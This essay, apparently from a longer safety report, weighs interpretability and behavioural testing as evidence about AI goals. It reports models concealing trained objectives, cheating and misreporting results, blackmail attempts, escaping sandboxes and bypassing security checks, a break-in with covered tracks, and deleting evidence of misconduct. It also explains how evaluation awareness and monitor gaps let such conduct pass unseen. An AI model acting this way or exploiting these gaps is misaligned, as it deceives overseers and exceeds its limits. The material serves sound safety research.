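In an *auditing game*, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Gurnee and colleagues, Marks's group trained a model to believe that *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, had certain fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The group also trained it to satisfy those biases and hide this from users. Sheshadri and colleagues say the group used adversarial training to make the model conceal its objective.

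Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could discover a model's objective with *white-box* access, which includes its internals, or *black-box* access, which covers only its inputs and outputs. Three of the four teams found the objective.

This is good evidence that people can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to conceal. It is less clear how much interpretability contributes, because a team with access to the model's internals may find its decisive clue elsewhere. Two of the study's techniques don't require that access. In one, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Both can reveal training material that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. An auditor who succeeds this way has learned about the training data rather than found a goal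 in the network, and there may be no such data to recover if nobody deliberately trained the goal into the model.

Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a detection rate, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Other games have turned out differently. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Jordan Taylor and others, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

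### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

To test on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours. These included a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, constant flattery, and faking solutions to programming problems that cannot be solved. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that behaved this way. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. There was one model for each combination of behaviour, training material and method, 56 in all.

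The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under examination, and in most conditions it had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It played 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool, in addition to chat | Access needed | Success rate |
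|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools did better than honesty steering but worse than the best black-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the tougher training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall on any type of model.

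Interpretability tools did help in particular cases. On one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

Part of the gap between white-box and black-box tools comes from how the investigator uses them. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of what their tools find, so these results are a poor guide to what an expert could do with the same features.

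The success rates also do not show how often the investigator would call a misaligned model aligned, or an aligned model misaligned, which an assessor needs to know. This is because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the investigator had to make ten guesses whatever it had found.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a method that found hidden reasoning in models people actually use. They looked for representations that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, at the current token and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, to separate the model's general tendencies from the peculiarities of one context. The result is a matrix *J*, which they apply to the activations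 *h* at that layer:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model output. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the thoughts that a person can describe and control.

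Sonnet 4.5 seems to rely on these representations for some kinds of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. But under the strongest suppression, its accuracy fell close to zero on questions that required several steps of reasoning that it didn't write out.

The lens also revealed reasoning that the model had not put into words. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 searched some code for a bug, found none, and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. Before the model had written anything about deception, "panic" appeared in the list at the point where it changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add".

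In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read in a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 trials. Its good behaviour was therefore partly due to recognising the test, though in most of the altered trials it still refused because blackmail is wrong.

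Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model from Marks's auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method, which does not correct for changes between layers, found neither word in the misaligned model. But the researchers knew the objective and looked for those two words. An auditor who did not know it would have had to notice them among many ordinary words.

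These findings are much better evidence for the presence of bad intentions than for their absence. A favourable result would be a list with no suspicious words. Treating that as evidence that the model has no dangerous goal assumes that the model would be ready to put such a goal into words. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim this. They found that automatic processing can bypass these representations, and they think a well-practised misaligned behaviour might do so too. For many tasks, they can't predict whether the model will use these representations.

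The lists are also crude. The lens looks for single tokens, so it may miss a concept that has no short name. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens does not show how the words in a list relate to one another, so "threat" and "shutdown" might mean that the model feels threatened, is planning a threat, or has just read about one.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. Afterwards, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks too. On a test of whether the model would admit that an earlier result was fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for the new words raised the score back to 0.22, so in this case the words reflected a real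 improvement.

If some other training taught a model to talk about honesty without making it more honest, the lens might still give an assessor the same reassuring list. The rule in Anthropic's sketch against training on the features would not prevent this, because the reflection training never used the lens.

### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

All these detection rates come from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and others that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a network's representations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

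Traces of the training documents may reveal more to an investigator than the goal itself does. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of attempts. Another model gave people from Anthropic only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped uncover this, but when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users presumably did in its training data.

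This may also affect the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model from a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which comes closer to natural misalignment. The model was first trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded for completing such tasks. It learned to cheat and became misaligned in broader ways that were not directly trained. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Many of these words already appeared before the model had received any rewards, so the lens may partly have detected the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. The words became more frequent after the rewards, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

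"Reward" and "bias" in Marks's model could have a similar origin, since its training covered biased reward models. A useful comparison would be a model that had learned the same facts about reward models but did not have the goal of exploiting them.

Some differences suggest the opposite. Many of the behaviours in AuditBench are habits, such as flattery, that show up in ordinary conversation. A goal that made a system wait for an opportunity might leave no trace in its outputs, which would make the internals relatively more valuable. A commenter on Nanda's post adds that companies put much more effort into making a product seem friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a real product's outputs may be less revealing.

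The measured success rates are probably too high for goals that nobody planted, but the comparison between white-box and black-box tools could shift in either direction. Perhaps the best guide to how hard the problem might be is the benchmark's toughest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training against confession. On these models, the investigator succeeded in 22.2% of attempts, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

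### How much to expect

The main argument for relying on interpretability is that a clever deceptive system can tell its assessors whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. If a safe system and a dangerous one gave the same answers in every test, assessors could tell them apart only by examining their internals. People now have to try tricks one at a time to find those that make a model give dangerous information. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that developers who could look inside the model might be able to block all such tricks systematically.

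Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now thinks that people who argue this are strict about the flaws of black-box tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Superposition and the errors of current tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if the system was not trying to hide anything. He does not expect either interpretability or black-box tests to be that reliable for systems far more intelligent than people without major breakthroughs.

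Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said that his team had turned from trying to understand whole models to work it could check on current ones. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had been more effective than complicated methods.

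Nanda still wants interpretability among the safeguards, partly because it can add "a valuable source of de-correlated signal". This is the claim that matters for a multi-legged argument, and the evidence for it is thin so far. In the two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, white-box tools found nothing that the best black-box tools missed. Taylor's sandbagging study shows that black-box methods can fail, but not that white-box methods would have succeeded on the same models. To support Nanda's claim, researchers would have to count how often both kinds of method miss the same misaligned model.

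One of his critics thinks that the search need not be complete. On this view, an AI system that is nearly aligned will either help its developers to correct it or deceive them while it waits, so the developers only need to know whether its general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be much easier to measure, but it would miss a system that deceived people rarely and only when it mattered.

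The best reason to expect more from interpretability is that AI systems may soon do most of the research. Nanda says he can't predict what the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work would achieve, and that these systems might inspect every feature in detail. This could make a completeness claim possible, although Anthropic had already noticed a difficulty with it in 2024. Its sketch assigned the labelling of features to a model too weak to deceive anyone, but the subtlest features might need a model strong enough to undermine the work. The developers would then have to establish that the labelling model was trustworthy before using its labels to judge another model.

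## What tests and track record can show about an AI system's goals

An assessor who can't rely on interpreting the network's internals can still observe what the system does. This requires no theory of how the network works, and developers can easily collect a lot of such evidence. Under ideal conditions, the assessor can use statistics to calculate exactly how strong the evidence from a clean record is. Judging a system's goals this way is difficult mostly because the conditions are far from ideal.

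### How long a clean run has to be

The nuclear assessors' figure of about 4,600 tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose that before testing, an assessor thinks every value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*. A system with pfd *p* gets through *n* independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor should then weight each value of *p* in proportion to that probability. The weights must total one, which makes the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The doubt about a claim that the pfd is below some bound *b* is the area under this curve from *b* to 1:

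doubt = (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹

For a bound of 0.001 and a doubt of 1%, *n* + 1 must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,602.9. The assessor therefore needs 4,602 failure-free demands, the number Littlewood gives. The 4,603 in his work with Bloomfield is instead the number of tests that a system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would have a 1% chance of passing.

For small bounds, the number of tests is close to 4.6 divided by the bound:

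| Claimed bound on the pfd | Clean demands needed for 99% confidence | Time at one demand a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | 9 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Greater confidence in the same bound is much cheaper. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes only about half as many tests again.

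On the same assumptions, the chance that the next *m* demands will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 clean demands, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 4,603. A million demands is not many for a popular AI system, but the chance that the next million would all be clean is less than 0.5%.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied this reasoning to aircraft software, where the target was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the assessor started with no relevant knowledge, the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, the program must already have run for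 a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

An assessor who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one example, the assessor wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the assessor essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

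Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers corrected a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the testers are soon left with those that rarely cause failures. Any correction may also introduce a new fault, and the testers need another long run without failures to show that it has not.

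The developer's earlier successes give only limited confidence in its next system. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no prior view of it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company whose last eight models all turned out well, the chance that the ninth does too is 90%, assuming it is the same kind of product as the others. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also found that a good development record combined with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

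Computers later became fast enough to simulate huge numbers of demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that this had eased the statistical limit. They pointed out that doubts about the test equipment and about how testers recognise a failure then matter more. They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what assessors can show depends on the system and the evidence they can get. AI developers can likewise run millions of test conversations, so their confidence depends mainly on the assumptions behind the tests.

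### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the test cases come from the same mix of situations as real use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the system they test is the one people will use. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy when the claim is about goals.

Testers can simulate a burst pipe realistically enough to test a reactor's protection software. To test an AI system for a dangerous goal, they would need to give it a real chance to do serious harm and get away with it. They cannot do that safely, and the system may notice that a simulated chance is not real. Such chances may also be very rare. If one task in a million offers one, a random sample of 4,600 tasks has a 99.5% chance of containing none. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on more limited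 tests and observations.

Failure is harder to recognise in an AI system than in reactor software, because an AI system can write a plausible but misleading account of its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that gave it an opportunity to cheat. The automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

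Tests that find no failures can cast doubt on how testers recognise failures, much as a successful proof can cast doubt on the specification. In an example from Littlewood, this doubt lowers an assessor's confidence in a claim about a system from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 tests without a failure. The assessor's starting beliefs are unusual, but a nearly perfect score on an honesty test is still some reason to check the grader.

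AI systems also change often. A new model or a corrected version is, strictly speaking, a new system, so its developer can use the old record only by arguing that the two are alike. Behaviour may change even if nobody alters the model. A system with a goal its overseers would not allow may behave differently once it gets more access, even though its goal is the same.

### Two explanations for the same record

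A system can behave well because it has good goals, or because good behaviour serves its other goals for now. It might expect bad behaviour to lead to retraining, or good behaviour to earn it more freedom. Bayes' theorem shows how much a test record should count in favour of the first explanation:

new odds of alignment = old odds × P(record if aligned) / P(record if misaligned)

If a misaligned system would produce the same record as an aligned one, the record doesn't change the probability that the system is aligned, however long it is.

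Suppose an assessor gives a system a 90% chance of being aligned, a 5% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 5% chance of being misaligned and patient. A careless system behaves badly in one test in a thousand, while a patient one never does so in tests. After 4,602 clean tests, the chance that the system is careless is close to zero, but the total chance of misalignment has fallen only from 10% to 5.3%. A million more clean tests would reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

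To tell an aligned system from a misaligned one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, researchers need tests in which the two would act differently. One approach is to give the system what looks like an opportunity to misbehave unobserved, which works only if the system believes the opportunity is real. Another is to run the same task twice, changing only whether the system believes it is being observed. An aligned system should behave much the same both times.

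peralice tried a version of this. In one environment designed to tempt a model into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. An assessor who saw only the labelled runs would think that Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often as it did without the label. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one environment can't show how the model behaves generally.

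Researchers also have to change the right belief in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Richard Qi and others at Anthropic reported in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. The model did no worse than an ordinary Claude on alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Making a test look less like a test would have hidden this model's problem.

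Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This kind of search doesn't measure how often a model fails, because the agents choose situations likely to cause trouble. But if a strong search finds no failures, that is better evidence about rare failures than finding none in the same number of random tasks.

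### Measuring evaluation awareness

The results of such tests depend on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 study of training against scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, looked at how often models write about being tested. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

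According to an account of the follow-up work by OpenAI, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased in o3 and newer models during some of the training meant to improve their abilities. The increase appeared in tests of ability and in games as well as in alignment tests. Developers therefore cannot expect to avoid this increase by keeping alignment tests out of the training data.

Recent studies have measured evaluation awareness by reading models' output, examining their internals, and comparing tests with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published the most informative comparison in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Statements that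 the model was being tested appeared in its written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's performance depends on what it thinks the test is for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

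This result makes it harder to correct for evaluation awareness. If awareness always improved behaviour, an assessor could treat a test score as the best the system was likely to do. Here it seems to have lowered the scores, so a bad result may be as misleading as a good one. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

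Models have also mistaken real cases for tests. If a model behaves well in real use partly because it thinks someone may be testing it, its record is accurate for now, but its behaviour may get worse once it becomes better at telling real use from tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report it published with the model, measures evaluation awareness from the inside. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. These are the shares of transcripts with such scores:

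| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without that, an assessor who learns that the model recognised the test in 43% of transcripts can't tell how much to discount the audit. The measurement also relies on interpretability, so if an assessor uses it to correct the behavioural results, the two legs of the argument are no longer separate.

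OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that assessors should check whether each test makes a model look more or less aligned than it is.

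Even these measurements may be too low. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report said that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. OpenAI similarly uses real conversations, but inconsistent replies from a simulated tool can reveal that the situation is artificial. Newer models may also easily recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

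Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers instead of finding them through research.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is behavioural evidence rather than a view of the model's internal workings, because the model produces it in the same way as its answers. The model can leave things out, and training can change what the text contains without changing what the model does.

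A model's written reasoning can still distinguish between explanations for the same action. Two models might both decline to copy a confidential file, one because the user asked it not to and the other because it has noticed a monitor. Their written reasoning may show this difference. Hsu and Arnesen could explain their surprising result only because the models had written down what they thought the test was for.

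As with interpretability, finding bad intentions in a transcript is much stronger evidence of misalignment than finding none is of alignment. A transcript without them is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned model would have written down its plans.

Models' written reasoning may be becoming less trustworthy. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to disguise its reasoning on purpose, though it can't yet do so consistently on more complicated problems. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* adds that these results came from tests in which OpenAI explicitly encouraged the model to evade monitoring, and that the company found no evidence of hidden information in the model's ordinary reasoning. For now, written reasoning seems most useful for tasks that the model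 can't do without writing much down.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an outside assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, in which Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If their reasoning would not reveal an attempt, the fact that nobody has seen one is much less reassuring.

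### A long-running model that had passed its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by a model that the company had designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI says the model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Employees then began using it in a limited, monitored way, and it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

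In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them publicly. The model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had stopped it. Its reasoning and its messages to the user both stated that it was trying to get past the check.

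Earlier models usually gave up when they met such restrictions. Their clean record could have meant that they respected the restrictions or only that they lacked persistence, and nobody had to decide which until a more persistent model came along. OpenAI had also designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods. More tests of the same length would have strengthened a claim about short tasks, but the failures happened on long ones. For example, the company found that models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs.

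OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use is a short record for a model whose first tests had missed so much.

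### The Hugging Face incident

Bensinger reports that in the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. The test was about cybersecurity, and according to Business Standard, the models had become focused on solving it and tried to get information about the evaluation itself. They misbehaved even though they knew about the evaluation, and because it tested ability, a good score does not show whether a system respects its limits.

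OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, Finance.ua reports. At that rate, three runs would have had an 86% chance of revealing the problem. OpenAI designed the test after it knew what could go wrong, so the rate is probably much higher than in ordinary use. But the result suggests that earlier testing missed the problem because it didn't include the right situation, rather than because it had too few runs.

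GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its target in the new test. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of runs. A hundred clean runs, for example, would show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate in similar situations is below about 4.5%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The model had also used outside tools and services without permission. Behavioural tests can therefore find serious problems before release, even in models that often detect that they are being tested. The same article lists other break-ins by OpenAI's agents that the company disclosed after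 the one at Hugging Face. Until someone noticed and reported them, the agents' record looked better than it was.

Anthropic had similar incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. This seems the right response, since the incidents showed that earlier good results had covered less than assessors thought.

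### Learning from real use

The main reply to these doubts about testing is that developers can also learn from real use. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release a model to a few users, watch it closely, and expand access as they learn. Real use solves the problem of unrepresentative test cases, at least for the users and tasks involved, and a popular system can soon build up a record of millions of tasks.

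A track record is a good way to learn about failures that people can survive and correct, but it works poorly for catastrophic ones. To show with 99% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million per task, a developer needs about 4.6 million tasks without one. If the true chance were exactly one in a million, there would be a 99% chance of at least one catastrophe during those tasks.

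Developers can hope that smaller failures will warn them before a serious one. The long-running model gave such a warning because it often broke rules in minor ways and wrote down what it was doing. A system that waited for a good opportunity to misbehave would give no such warning, and its track record would look best just before it misbehaved.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi objects that even when there are warnings, a developer may correct only the symptoms. If the underlying problem is that the model will get around restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task, each correction removes some visible failures but leaves the tendency in place. OpenAI has some evidence against this, since it found that improving on tests based on real incidents also made models safer in later use. But a model that had learned only to avoid the failures its developers look for would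 show the same improvement.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings of software so that nobody has to depend on it being extremely reliable. For an AI system, this means limiting what it could do before anyone stopped it, which makes the first failure easier to tolerate. These limits also make the track record less informative. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, the developer learns less about what the model would have done without it, so a clean record under tight restrictions gives little reason to loosen them.

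## Causes that can make all three kinds of evidence fail together

Kinds of evidence that look separate may still share a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several of them give a false pass at once. There are at least six candidates for claims about an AI system's goals. Researchers have tested some on current models, while others are supported mostly by argument.

### A wrong definition of alignment

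All three kinds of evidence depend on some idea of what misalignment is. Mathematicians write it into the specification, interpretability researchers use it to choose which features to look for, and testers use it to decide which actions count as failures. If they all start from the same mistaken idea, a misaligned system can pass all three checks even if each group does its work without any other error.

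If a developer equates misalignment with deception, all three kinds of evidence can miss misalignment that a model doesn't hide. OpenAI's long-running model worked around a security check and told its user that it was doing so. A search for features related to deception might find nothing in such a model, and the model might score well on an honesty test. Even a proof that its statements always matched its beliefs would not have stopped it from working around the check.

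Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that a mathematical guarantee can permit catastrophic outcomes if it formalises safety too narrowly. Nobody has measured how often a shared definition misleads assessors about a system's goals, but the definitions they use in practice are much narrower than the claim that the system is aligned. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 5 for misalignment, it mainly examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. AISI acknowledges in Anthropic's system card for the model that the tests did not cover other routes to harm.

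Developers could weaken this link by having each group write its own definition from different material, such as accident records or users' complaints. Open-ended testing also helps, because a tester can report that something seems wrong even if no definition covers it. But separate groups can still make the same mistake, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where students at two universities misunderstood the same geometry.

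### Interpretability tools that learn from behaviour

Interpretability is supposed to provide a check on behavioural evidence, but researchers often use behavioural evidence to build interpretability tools. Suppose someone labels a thousand of a model's answers as honest or deceptive, then trains a probe on the labels. Any deceptive answer that fools the labeller enters the training data as an honest one, so the probe will tend to miss the same kind of deception as the labeller.

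Behaviour can also determine which transcripts researchers examine with interpretability tools. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. A Claude-based investigator compared the descriptions with what the model had written, mostly in transcripts that behavioural monitors had flagged as concerning.

This revealed things that the text alone did not. While auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At that point, the tool's descriptions of the model's activations included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

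An investigator that reads only flagged transcripts can't correct the monitors' misses. Suppose the monitors flag 80% of bad transcripts, and the investigator would recognise 90% of the bad transcripts it read. However good it was, it would never see the 20% that the monitors miss. If it read every transcript and its mistakes were independent of the monitors', only 2% of bad transcripts would be missed by both.

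Researchers can avoid relying on behavioural labels by comparing a model's activations on two prompts that differ in a known way. For example, one prompt states that the model is being tested and the other that it is having a conversation. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction that should represent being tested. Researchers can also examine random transcripts alongside flagged ones. A proof is vulnerable to errors in behavioural labels only if it takes its terms from an interpretability tool that relies on those labels.

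### Systems that can tell testing from use

A system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass behavioural tests. It may also pass an interpretability check, because researchers often record activations during those same tests, when the system may have no reason to form the plan they are looking for. The same behaviour can undermine a proof that covers only inputs resembling the tests, but not one that covers every possible input.

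In 2025 Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic investigated by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and retesting it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers had found some of these by checking which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested, so they were partly relying on behavioural labels. The other four came from contrasting prompts. The researchers steered the model away from a direction at every token and measured how often it misbehaved:

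| Test | Responses that mentioned being tested, before suppression | Misbehaviour before suppression | Highest misbehaviour after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented opportunities to misbehave | More than 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Opportunities related to financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the invented situations, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. It normally refused, but with one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

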